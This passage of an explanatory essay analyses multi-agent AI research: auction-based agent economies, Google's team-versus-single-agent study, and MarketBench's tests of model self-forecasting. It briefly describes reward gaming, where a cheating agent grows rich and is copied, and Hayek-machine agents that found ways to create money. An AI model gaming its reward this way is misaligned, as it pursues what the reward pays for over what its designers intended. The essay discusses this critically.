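The first time a new agent wakes, it bids slightly more than the highest rival bid, so every newcomer gets at least one turn. After that its bid never changes, so an agent can't bid more for a task it is good at and can only decide whether to wake up. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the models choose their own bids, but fixed bids worked best. In the final tests, all payments stop as well, and the bids become a fixed order of priority.

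Suppose three agents act in turn, bidding 2, 3 and 5, and the last one's action earns a reward of 10.

| | Pays | Receives from next agent | Profit if reward is 10 | Profit if reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second agent | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Third agent | 5 | – | 5 | −5 |

The three profits add up to 8, which is the reward minus the 2 that went to the house. The first agent never receives the reward, but it earns money because its step left the work in a state that the second agent would pay for.

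Competition then passes more of the value back to earlier agents. Because the third agent makes a profit of 5, a rival that does the job equally well can bid slightly more and still profit. As more rivals arrive, the price of the last turn rises towards 10, and the second agent's income rises with it. Rivals then bid more for the second turn, which raises the first agent's income. Kwee and colleagues observed the end result in a small maze with a reward of 100, where every agent's bid converged to 100.

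If the reward is 0, only the third agent loses money, even if the first agent made the mistake. After enough failures the third agent goes bankrupt. If nobody else will buy the turn, the second agent then loses 3 on each failure, and once it goes bankrupt the first agent loses 2. Losses therefore also pass backwards, but they may bankrupt two good agents before reaching the bad one. Economy of Minds limits the damage in training by replaying a task after a bankruptcy and restoring the survivors' earlier wealth, so the first two agents don't keep their profits from that attempt.

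A better third agent would stay inactive when the earlier work is bad, and the population can learn this. When the task was to improve a program, agents at first wasted resource-intensive evaluations on edits that made no difference. The evaluating agent's prompt then changed to require lighter checks first. Once buyers become selective, a careless early agent loses its income sooner.

Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids end up close to the true value of a turn. The proof assumes that the same situations keep recurring, that payoffs don't drift, and that good newcomers keep arriving. The experiments in mathematics, finance, science and data routing had between 30 and 100 training tasks or episodes, so the theorem is weak evidence of how accurate the bids were in practice.

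### Five tasks and their baselines

Qi and colleagues deliberately restricted the agents. In mathematics, each agent could write only about 128 tokens at a time, and in finance, each had one of four tools. For the other tasks, the researchers split the work into roles such as planner and verifier. The single-agent baselines had no such limits, and two of them, GEA and OpenEvolve, also improved through repeated attempts.

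| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, % correct | mean 43.9, best run 57.0 (15.9 before training) | unrestricted agent 51.9 |
| Competition mathematics with Gemma 2 9B, % correct | 45.1 (4.2 before training) | unrestricted agent 44.3 |
| Research on company filings, % correct | 60.0 (45.0 before training) | unrestricted agent 45.0; GEA 50.0; debate 50.0 |
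| Open-ended scientific research, % correct | mean 8.5, best 20.0 | GEA mean 1.8, best 5.0 |
| Chip scheduling, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | unrestricted agent 43.1; conventional search program 80.2 |
| Routing data between clouds, cost in dollars (lower is better) | mean 673, best 657 | OpenEvolve 930; best of 30 team attempts without a market 999 |

The headline mathematics score for a society of restricted Llama agents is 57.0%, against 51.9% for the unrestricted agent, but it comes from the best run. The mean is 43.9%, eight points below the unrestricted agent, and appears only with the ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a system). Comparing the best of several runs with a single published figure favours the group. For the science task, Qi and colleagues averaged over checkpoints saved during training, some of them early. If they did the same in mathematics,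 the mean understates the finished system's performance. Still, the figures are much better evidence of a large improvement over the untrained group than of an advantage over one ordinary agent.

The restrictions matter too, because nobody using Llama has to limit it to 128 tokens, and removing the limit is much easier than building an economy. The society also practised on 100 problems, while the unrestricted agent's score is the officially published one, achieved without such practice. A fairer test would let a single agent revise its own prompt on the same problems.

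GEA comes closer to that, because its agents have every tool and learn from experience. Economy of Minds beat it in finance by 60% to 50%, but that is a gap of only two questions on a 20-question test. In the ablation study, the full system averaged 52.5%, only half a question better than GEA's score. In science, the best score was four questions out of 20 (20%), against one for GEA.

In chip scheduling, the agents had to arrange 24 calculations from an image-recognition network so that a chip would use little energy and time. The group's result was about 9% better than the single agent's. The single agent achieved about nine-tenths of the group's improvement over the conventional program, so most of that improvement came from using a language model at all.

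The strongest case is data routing, where the agents improved a program that sends data between cloud regions. Even their average result was about 28% cheaper than OpenEvolve's. A team that made 30 attempts without the market got no lower than $999, so repeated sampling doesn't explain the result. But Economy of Minds also carried its program over from one episode to the next. If the 30 attempts each started afresh, as is usual for such a baseline, some of the gain came from building on earlier work rather than from the market.

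Qi and colleagues note that their system needed 30 episodes and OpenEvolve 300 iterations, but these units aren't comparable. The ten episodes for which they list every step had about 11 auctions each. With only the six starting agents, 30 such episodes would involve about 320 actions and 1,900 wake-up decisions, each requiring a model call. None of the five comparisons establishes an advantage over the equal-budget baseline. John reports that the team plans to compare a group against both a stronger model and a single model given more computation per problem, all on equivalent budgets.

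### Market or evolution?

The ablations in finance help to show which parts of the economy matter.

| Version | Mean % correct | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No altered copies of wealthy agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Single unrestricted agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Removing the auction lowered scores by 4.5 points on average, or about one question in 20. Removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered them by 26.5 points and left the group far behind a single agent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts after success and failure. The payments may still matter, because they determine which agents count as successes. None of the ablations isolates that effect, for example by keeping the rewriting but splitting each reward equally among the agents that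 acted. In mathematics, raising rent tenfold, cutting rewards to a fifth, or quadrupling them reduced the mean to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

Some of the learning reduced the division of labor among agents. In one science run, selection concentrated much of the skill in one line of agents. The agent that carried out calculations began with four general instructions and ended with eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. It had taken over much of the verifier's work. An early success took ten turns and five roles, while a later one took three turns, though another late task again took ten.

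Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with all four finance tools would take over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists spread. They conclude that narrow agents are more precise and so more competitive. The bidding rule complicates this conclusion because each newcomer starts just above its rivals, so an agent's place in the order depends partly on when it arrived.

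### Who steers an economy of agents

No agent in Economy of Minds plans the whole job, and an auction determines which agent acts next. John quotes Chloe Huangyuan Su, the second author, as saying that humans don't need to define the structure of the collaboration in advance. But the researchers did define a good deal of it by writing the starting roles and setting the starting wealth, the limits on population and the number of turns. In the data-routing task, only agents with the finalizer role could bid near the end.

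The reward has the most influence. For data routing, the *Economy of Minds* project page defines it as the fraction by which a new program cuts the original cost of about $1,035, with a minimum of zero. A program that costs $657 earns about 0.365. Under this formula, a slightly cheaper design earns more than one that is much easier for people to understand. Agents that use turns to improve readability earn nothing extra and still pay rent, so nobody has to tell them to ignore it.

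Rent also affects which skills survive. Suppose an agent catches a serious fault that occurs in one task in 50, and earns 3 each time. At a rent of 0.1 per task, it pays 5 over 50 tasks to earn 3, and eventually goes bankrupt. At 0.05 it pays 2.5 and survives. A designer who raises the rent to save computing could unintentionally remove a rarely needed safety check.

Qi and colleagues prove that, if conditions stay stable, an agent that always bids more than its work brings in will go bankrupt. This protects the group from agents that waste its money, but not from one that earns the reward by cheating, since that agent would grow rich and be copied. The Hayek machine's agents behaved similarly when they found ways to create money. The agents in such an economy collectively work toward whatever the reward pays for, which may not be what the designer intended.

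Whoever runs the program can stop it directly. Cutting off the reward would take longer, because in the three-agent example the first two agents keep earning until the third runs out of money. The designers also control the rules at present, but John describes Su's interest in moving from economies to "institutions of minds", in which agents could propose rule changes, such as a lower rent or a different reward. The designers' control would then depend on whether they had to approve such changes.

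## Google's comparison of agent teams with single agents

Miller and Drexler expected programs to form firms wherever trading would cost more than it saved. That argument comes from *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), in which the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so good at allocating work. He answered that using a market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. A publisher that bought each hour of editing from whichever editor offered the best terms would have to find out what editors charge, agree a contract for every job and check the results. Hiring an editor replaces these many small contracts with a single one, under which the editor follows instructions within agreed limits.

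Giving instructions within a firm also has a cost. As a firm takes on more tasks, each new one is harder to manage, and managers make more mistakes about who should do what. A firm therefore stops growing when managing one more task would cost more than buying it from outside. If AI agents make dealings between firms cheaper, firms may stop growing at a smaller size.

Agents with the same owner don't need contracts with each other, but they do have coordination overhead. They send messages, wait for each other, repeat each other's work and misunderstand their instructions. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying how firms grow to learn how to enlarge agent systems. One way is to compare two designs that differ by one agent, which applies Coase's question about the last task to the last agent.

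### A model of coordination overhead

Suppose one agent can finish a job in 1 unit of time. A fraction *s* of the job has to happen in sequence, so only one agent can work on it, but *n* agents can divide the rest equally. Each agent after the first also adds *c* of coordination time. The team then needs

*T*(*n*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1).

With *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.01, nine agents need 0.2 + 0.089 + 0.08, or about 37% of the time one agent needs. Adding the ninth agent saves 0.011 by sharing the work and adds 0.01 of coordination. A tenth would save only 0.009 and still add 0.01, so the team should stop at nine, for the same reason that Coase's firm stops growing. Eighty agents take as long as one, and a hundred take 20% longer.

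Teams are much less useful if most of the job is sequential. With *s* = 0.8, the best team has four or five agents and cuts the time by only 12%. Teams also do worse if every pair of agents has to coordinate, which changes the last term to *cn*(*n* − 1)/2. With *s* back at 0.2, the best team again has four or five agents and takes 46% as long as one agent, while 13 agents are slower than one. This is one argument for an orchestrator, because each worker then has to coordinate only with the orchestrator.

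The model describes how fast agents finish a job, not how capable they are. Nine agents kept running until the job is done use 3.3 times as much agent time as one agent would need.

Real teams may also have a best size, but it depends on what one measures. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents that built applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

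### Four kinds of team

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarise a study in which researchers from Google and universities compared four kinds of team with a single agent:

- In an independent team, three agents work without communicating. A final step joins their answers together but doesn't compare them or hold a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents over up to five rounds. This is a small hierarchy.
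- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus. This is a peer network.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages directly.

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small, cheap ones to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main tests, all members of a team used the same model, so comparing the team with a single agent also compared it with its best member. Every architecture had the same tools and task instructions.

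Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the first two versions of the study covered 180 configurations (combinations of model, architecture and benchmark), and the third covers 260. The original four benchmarks tested financial research, web research, office tasks and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. The third version adds two benchmarks of 20 tasks each, one on repairing faults in real software and one on working from a computer's command line.

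The researchers wanted to give every architecture the same computing budget, but their own figures suggest they only partly succeeded. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for all systems. Yet their listed settings allow a single agent ten steps, three debating agents a total of 27, and three agents under an orchestrator up to 45. Their figures for successes per thousand tokens also imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the budgets as approximately matched, and only on the number of steps.

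This casts more doubt on the teams' wins than on their losses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that if a team fails to beat an agent that used fewer resources, the comparison should count against the team, since an agent with an equal budget would presumably do at least as well. If the team wins, the extra resources may be the reason.

### Gains and losses by type of task

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

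| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |
| Minecraft crafting | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Across the six benchmarks and four kinds of team, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents on average. But centralised teams performed 81% better in finance, and independent teams performed 70% worse in Minecraft.

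The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, whereas a single agent searched one source after another and covered less. But independent teams, whose members didn't communicate, already gained 20 of the 28 points. They used only about 1.3 times as many tokens as single agents, averaged over the original benchmarks. Most of the benefit in finance therefore seems to have come from covering more material, with an orchestrator adding a smaller amount and using many more tokens.

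Crafting in Minecraft is close to the opposite case. A single agent made a wall in three actions: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. The team spent its budget on messages about the task.

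Teams showed no clear benefit on either of the two newer benchmarks. In software repair, all three kinds of communicating team scored within three points of the single agent, a difference that means little when each model attempted only 20 tasks. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did clearly worse on average than single agents. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, centralised teams beat single agents in only five of 18 comparisons on these two benchmarks.

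### How errors multiply

Kim and Liu report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. They describe amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result, and credit orchestrators with catching errors before passing work on. The figures can't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed on 53% of tasks in the original four benchmarks.

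The third version of the study separates two measures. One, which gives the larger figures, is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The other is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work from errors, relative to a single agent | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
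| Failure rate, relative to a single agent | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

By the second measure, independent teams failed 18% more often than single agents, while the other teams failed about as often as single agents. The first measure did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of a team.

Checking seems to catch some kinds of mistake. In 16% to 25% of cases, agents working alone left out facts they had already established, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But more elaborate coordination also led to misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

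The final step for the independent teams only pasted their answers together, so their poor results don't show that isolated agents perform badly. A vote or a test of each answer might have done much better, as it did in the experiments on debate. Without that baseline, the study can't show what communication itself contributes.

Kim and Liu present centralisation as a safety feature. In all these teams, the benchmark set the goal and the work ended at a limit on rounds, so an orchestrator decided only who did what. The tests measured only mistakes, and an orchestrator that notices a wrong figure may still let through work that breaks a rule. Shen and colleagues found worse conduct alongside better work in their tests.

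### What happens as the single agent improves

A team has less to add when one agent already does well. The researchers conclude that coordination brings diminishing returns once a single agent completes about 45% of tasks. They derive this figure from an equation fitted to all the results. Apart from a small adjustment for duplicated work, the equation makes the effect of adding agents proportional to

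0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% of tasks.

The two newer benchmarks appear to fit this well. In all nine cases where a model alone scored below 45%, the best of its four teams did better. Across nine cases where it scored 45% or more, only one team did better, by a single task. But picking the best of four teams favours teams. If all five architectures were equally good, the best team would outscore the single agent about four times in five, ignoring ties. A single agent that scored low through bad luck would be especially easy to beat, so chance could produce some of this pattern.

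The statistical support is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They call the diminishing benefit their most robust finding and give it a p-value of 0.004. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) But the 0.004 belongs to a different term in the equation, which shows only that configurations score higher where single agents score higher. The term for the diminishing benefit has a p-value of 0.105 in the same test, which allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The threshold is also imprecise, since the uncertainty in the 0.040 alone would put it anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above.

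Strong agents probably gain less from teams, but a single-agent score of 45% is not a reliable dividing line. Single agents scored below 45% on command-line tasks, yet three of the four kinds of team did worse on average. On office tasks, single agents scored well above 45%, and decentralised teams still did slightly better.

### Predicting the best architecture

The researchers also used their equation to choose an architecture in advance. They picked the best one for 87% of the configurations they had held back, compared with 20% when choosing at random and 54% when choosing by the model's ability alone. The equation was less accurate at predicting scores. Kim and Liu report that the first version explained 51% of the variation in scores. With two more benchmarks, this fell to 37%, or 41% with a different measure of a model's ability.

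The held-back configurations came from benchmarks that the equation had already seen. Three newer models, tested on web research, gave it a harder test.

| | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Centralised team | 48 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Decentralised team | 50 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid team | 56 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

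The equation ranked the hybrid team first for all three models and was wrong each time. It also overestimated the single agents by 7 to 18 points. Its predictions for centralised teams were much closer. The equation is a useful summary of the tests that produced it, but a developer with a new model or a new kind of task would do better to run a small trial.

As a practical lesson from the study, Kim and Liu warn that coordination becomes disproportionately harder when a task needs many tools. The benchmark results don't show this clearly. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, which had 16 tools, and centralised teams did much worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, which had two. The term in the equation meant to capture the problem has the opposite effect. It favours less efficient architectures as the number of tools grows, and the single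 agent is the most efficient one. The term's p-value rises to 0.205 when the researchers allow for similarities within benchmarks.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives nearly the opposite advice. It cites having many tools, often 20 or more, as a reason to split work among specialist agents, because a single agent struggles to choose the right tool. A simpler remedy may be a search function, which Anthropic also describes, that lets one agent look up tools when it needs them. Anthropic reports that this can reduce token use by up to 85%.

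### Larger and more varied teams

Most teams in the Google study had three workers, but the researchers also tried up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Teams using the weaker model did best with seven agents, and decentralised teams using the stronger one did best with fewer. The number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. On the researchers' fitted curve, a team of six needs about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157, compared with 7 for a single agent. If the total budget stays the same as the team grows, each agent soon has little left for its own work. The curve is a poor guide to teams of a thousand agents, which needn't all talk to each other.

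Identical agents also tend to repeat each other. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members. Sixteen identical agents that voted were right 65.3% of the time, while two agents with different models and different personas (instructions such as "you are a careful logician") were right 67.7% of the time. Changing only the personas made little difference. When each type of group was at its best size, accuracy was 65.5% for identical agents, 66.0% for those with different personas, 71.5% for those with different models, and 76.9% for those that differed in both.

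The results for identical agents are averages over three small models, so a mixed group could beat that average and still do worse than the best of the three models alone. The tasks were questions that agents answered without tools. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, combining two different small models reduced the overlap in their errors but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points.

Mixing models can also mean replacing strong agents with weak ones. In the Google researchers' tests, centralised teams that mixed models scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. Variety therefore seems most useful when the agents are about equally good.

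### Small agents against a larger model

A team of small models might still be a cheap substitute for a large one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, using models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the team, an orchestrator could call on a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, all using the 8-billion-parameter model. The single agents had the same kinds of tools and used them directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the single agents and the orchestrator reasoned step by step before acting.

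| Benchmark | Small model alone | Team of small models | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks that need tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| MuSiQue (chains of facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The team clearly beat the large model only in mathematics. On GAIA, the main test of tool use, they tied. When the other agents also reasoned step by step, the team reached 24.8%, answering three more of the 165 questions correctly. But the team achieved these results faster, averaging 8.5 seconds per question against 34.3 for the large model.

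Teamwork probably contributed little to the mathematics result. Once the orchestrator reasoned before acting, it almost stopped calling on the other agents for these problems. Removing the programmer raised the score from 55% to 60%, but removing the shared memory lowered it to 36.7%. That memory held a plan and short notes on each step. A single agent could also keep such a memory, but Żywot and colleagues did not test one that did.

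The same memory explains much of why the team used fewer tokens. A single agent reread its entire history at every step and used about 19,500 tokens per question, while the team used at most 11,700. The small team did better than the same model working alone with more tokens, which satisfies Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, but it might not beat a better-designed single agent.

Żywot and colleagues also found that the orchestrator mattered more than its workers. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter workers with workers a fifth the size left the GAIA score unchanged at 23.0%, and using 32-billion-parameter workers raised it only to 23.6%. The Google researchers found the reverse in web research. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by 2 to 5 points. Which role needs the better model may depend on whether planning the search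 is harder than carrying it out.

### When a team beats an equal-budget agent

A team is most likely to beat a single agent with the same budget when the work divides into parts that need little discussion, or when the single agent can't make good use of everything in its context. The finance results support the first condition, although the teams and single agents had only roughly equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* tests the second more carefully. It gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Debate was the most consistently strong of the five. The table gives average accuracy over two sets of questions that require chaining several facts.

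| Limit on thinking tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, % correct | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| Debate, % correct | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 |

Teams did better with a limit of 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. At higher limits, the single agent led by at most three points, and by almost nothing at the highest. The single agent also used fewer thinking tokens than the teams, so the result is stronger than the small gaps suggest. Still, the main argument against using a team for these questions is that it adds cost and complexity without improving the answers.

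The result changed when the experimenters heavily damaged the text that the agents worked from. The single agent stayed ahead of a team whose members worked one after another when 30% of the tokens were replaced by random ones, but the team was clearly better at 70%. Breaking the problem into steps seems to have helped the agents separate useful text from noise. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead, so a long or untidy context doesn't by itself justify using one.

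An agent's context often fills up with material from earlier parts of a job. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. A second agent can read 2,000 tokens of order history and pass on the 50 to 100 that matter. This works because the summary is short and its required contents are clear in advance.

Other ways of dividing work are less successful. Anthropic reports that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, and often take longer. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Each agent needed to know why the others had made their choices, but they lost some of that information at every handover. Anthropic recommends having one agent write both a feature and its tests,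 and splitting work only where the parts need different information. A separate checker can still be useful, because it can test a finished program without knowing how it was written.

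## MarketBench and agents that bid for work

An orchestrator that assigns work has to guess which agent can do each part, and an agent may be a better judge of what it can do. Its context may already hold the relevant files, or it may lack a tool the job needs. In a market, agents could reveal this information through their bids. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether language models know enough about their own abilities to bid sensibly.

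### Rules that make honesty pay

An agent has private information when it knows something that whoever allocates the work does not. Hayek worried that such knowledge is too dispersed to collect, and its owners may also lie about it. Mechanism design looks for rules that still produce the result a designer wants. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) applies it to markets and firms, because both have to allocate resources despite private information.

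Suppose a job costs an agent $0.60, and the buyer pays the winner whatever it asked for. The agent would make no profit by bidding its true cost, so it asks for more, perhaps $0.75. The buyer can't tell a padded bid from a high cost, and may hire an agent with higher costs that padded its bid less.

*Popular information*, an introduction on the Nobel Prize website, credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with introducing the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972. Rules are incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is each participant's best policy. Under the revelation principle, which economists formulated in the 1970s, designers lose nothing by considering only such rules. Whatever outcome a set of rules produces when everyone acts strategically, some incentive-compatible rules can produce it too. Suppose the buyer offers to pad the agent's bid. The agent reports its true cost of $0.60,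 and the buyer's program enters the $0.75 that the agent would have chosen. The result is the same as before, but the agent now has no reason to lie, because a false report would only lead to a bid that suits it less well.

A simpler way to get honest bids is to pay a price that the bidder can't influence. The buyer seals a price in an envelope. If the agent's bid is no higher than that price, the agent gets the job and receives the sealed price, not its bid. An agent with a cost of $0.60 that bids $0.75 will miss a job at $0.70 that would have earned it 10 cents. If it bids $0.45, it may have to do the job for $0.50 and lose 10 cents. A false bid changes the outcome only if the sealed price falls between that bid and the true cost, and then it always hurts the agent, so the agent never gains by lying.

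The same reasoning applies to an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, because a rival's bid sets the price. The reasoning fails if an agent can change the price, for example by arranging for its closest rival to bid higher.

### A cheap agent and an expensive one

Fradkin and Krishnan use a simple model to explain what a buyer gains from bids. A finished task is worth *v* to the buyer. One agent is cheap, and the other costs more but succeeds more often. The cheap agent can still sometimes do a task that the expensive one can't.

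Suppose a finished task is worth $10, and an attempt costs $1 with the cheap agent and $3 with the expensive one. Both agents can do 50% of the tasks, only the expensive one can do another 30%, only the cheap one can do 10%, and neither can do the last 10%.

| Rule | Tasks finished | Average cost | Average value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the expensive agent | 80% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
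| Always use the cheap agent | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Run both | 90% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Market | 90% | $1.50 | $7.50 |

In the market, the buyer pays only for success, so an agent that can't do a task doesn't bid. The cheapest capable agent gets the work, and if no agent can do it, none tries. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that, whenever *v* is greater than both agents' costs, the market does at least as well as the other three rules. It does strictly better than any of them that would sometimes choose the wrong agent, pay for two successes or pay for a hopeless attempt.

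The proof assumes that each agent knows, before bidding, whether it can do the task. If the cheap agent wrongly believes it can do everything, it wins every job, and the market yields the same $5 as always using the cheap agent. Fradkin and Krishnan think a weaker signal would be enough in practice, as long as it gives the buyer new information.

The model also leaves out an obvious alternative, in which a buyer with a reliable test tries the cheap agent first and calls the expensive one only if the cheap one fails. In the example, this rule finishes 90% of tasks at an average cost of $2.20, for a net value of $6.80. The market beats it by only 70 cents, and the rule doesn't require agents to know their own abilities.

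Fradkin and Krishnan argue that language models can have much private information, even though there are only a few leading models and a buyer can test them all, because nobody can fully predict from a model's design how it will do on a particular task. Besides its model, an agent has tools, instructions and stored context, which may belong to another company. But even if a buyer can't predict whether a model will succeed, the model may not be able to either.

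### What to bid when success is uncertain

Agents usually have only a probability of success, *p*. Suppose an agent wins a contract at price *r*. It receives *r* if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and pays for its tokens either way. Its expected profit is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × penalty − token cost.

Setting this to zero gives the lowest price worth accepting:

break-even bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

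With a token cost of $0.10, a penalty of $2 and a 0.8 chance of success, the break-even bid is $0.50 / 0.8, or about $0.63. If the agent thinks its chance is 0.6, it bids $0.90 / 0.6 = $1.50 and loses every contract priced between $0.63 and $1.50 that it should have won. If it thinks its chance is 0.9, it bids about $0.33. It will accept a contract at $0.40 expecting to make $0.06, but it will lose $0.18 on average.

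Both mistaken agents bid honestly. The rule gives them no reason to misreport, and their bids are correct given the probabilities they believe.

### Ninety-three tasks and six models

Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source Python programs with tests that show whether a repair works. Each model read each task and estimated its probability of success and the number of tokens it would use. The researchers compared these forecasts with actual attempts, then simulated auctions.

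Each auction had one bidder and a random price between $0 and $1, like the price in the envelope. The experimenters calculated the bids from the models' forecasts using the formula above, with a penalty of $2. The models therefore could not bid strategically, and the auctions tested only how good their forecasts were. The last column of the table gives the profit of a bidder that knows in advance which tasks it can solve.

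| Model | Stated success, % | Actual success, % | Auctions won, % | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.6 | 28.2 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 29.3 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9 | 80.6 | 84.6 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 80.6 | 5.4 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3 | 79.6 | 5.3 | $0.007 | $0.227 |
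| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 75.3 | 21.6 | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models were about equally good at the work but differed widely in confidence. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Opus each solved 80.6% of the tasks, yet Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions as GPT-5.2.

Token forecasts were worse. Gemini forecast about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Across all the models, the median forecast was about a fifth of actual use. (The paper's text gives a fiftieth, but the two researchers' summary on Krishnan's blog Strange Loop Canon, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, attributes that figure to Gemini alone.) *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found the same bias in eight models on 500 similar tasks, even though the agents could inspect the program before forecasting. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Two older Claude models spent more than twice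 as much on the forecast as on the task, which is a large transaction cost for a bid.

Gemini, the most overconfident model, earned the most partly because of how Fradkin and Krishnan set up the auction. With a $2 penalty for failure, an agent that gives itself less than a two-thirds chance of success must bid above $1 to break even, and no auction's price was ever that high. All three GPT models' average forecasts were below two-thirds, so they bid too high to win most auctions. Gemini's low bids won it many unprofitable contracts but also nearly all the profitable ones. Because it succeeded four times in five, it earned more this way than it would have by rarely taking part.

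Gemini's profit of $0.303 is still hard to explain. Under the published rules, a bidder with Gemini's average confidence and success rate would make only six or seven cents per task, about as much as the Claude models. The share of auctions won is a more reliable guide to the effect of overconfidence than profit.

### Why showing models their record helped so little

In a follow-up, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short record of its results on the other tasks, including its success rate, how over- or underconfident it had been, and how far it had underestimated its token use. The models' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. But average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and the gap to full information hardly changed.

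In this auction, most of an agent's possible gain comes from knowing which tasks it will fail rather than from knowing its average success rate. An agent that succeeds 80.6% of the time, pays nothing for tokens and always bids on that average would earn about $0.11 per task. If it also knew which tasks it would fail, it would earn about $0.40.

The models were poor at that. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Seeing their records improved the models' score from 0.184 to 0.169, but that was still slightly worse than the 0.166 they would have scored by stating 79% for every task and every model.

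### Fifty tasks with live bidding

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a working system in which the same six models bid for 50 of the tasks. Each model stated a price and a probability of success. The operator gave the task to the bidder with the highest score:

score = *p* × (value of task − price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost.

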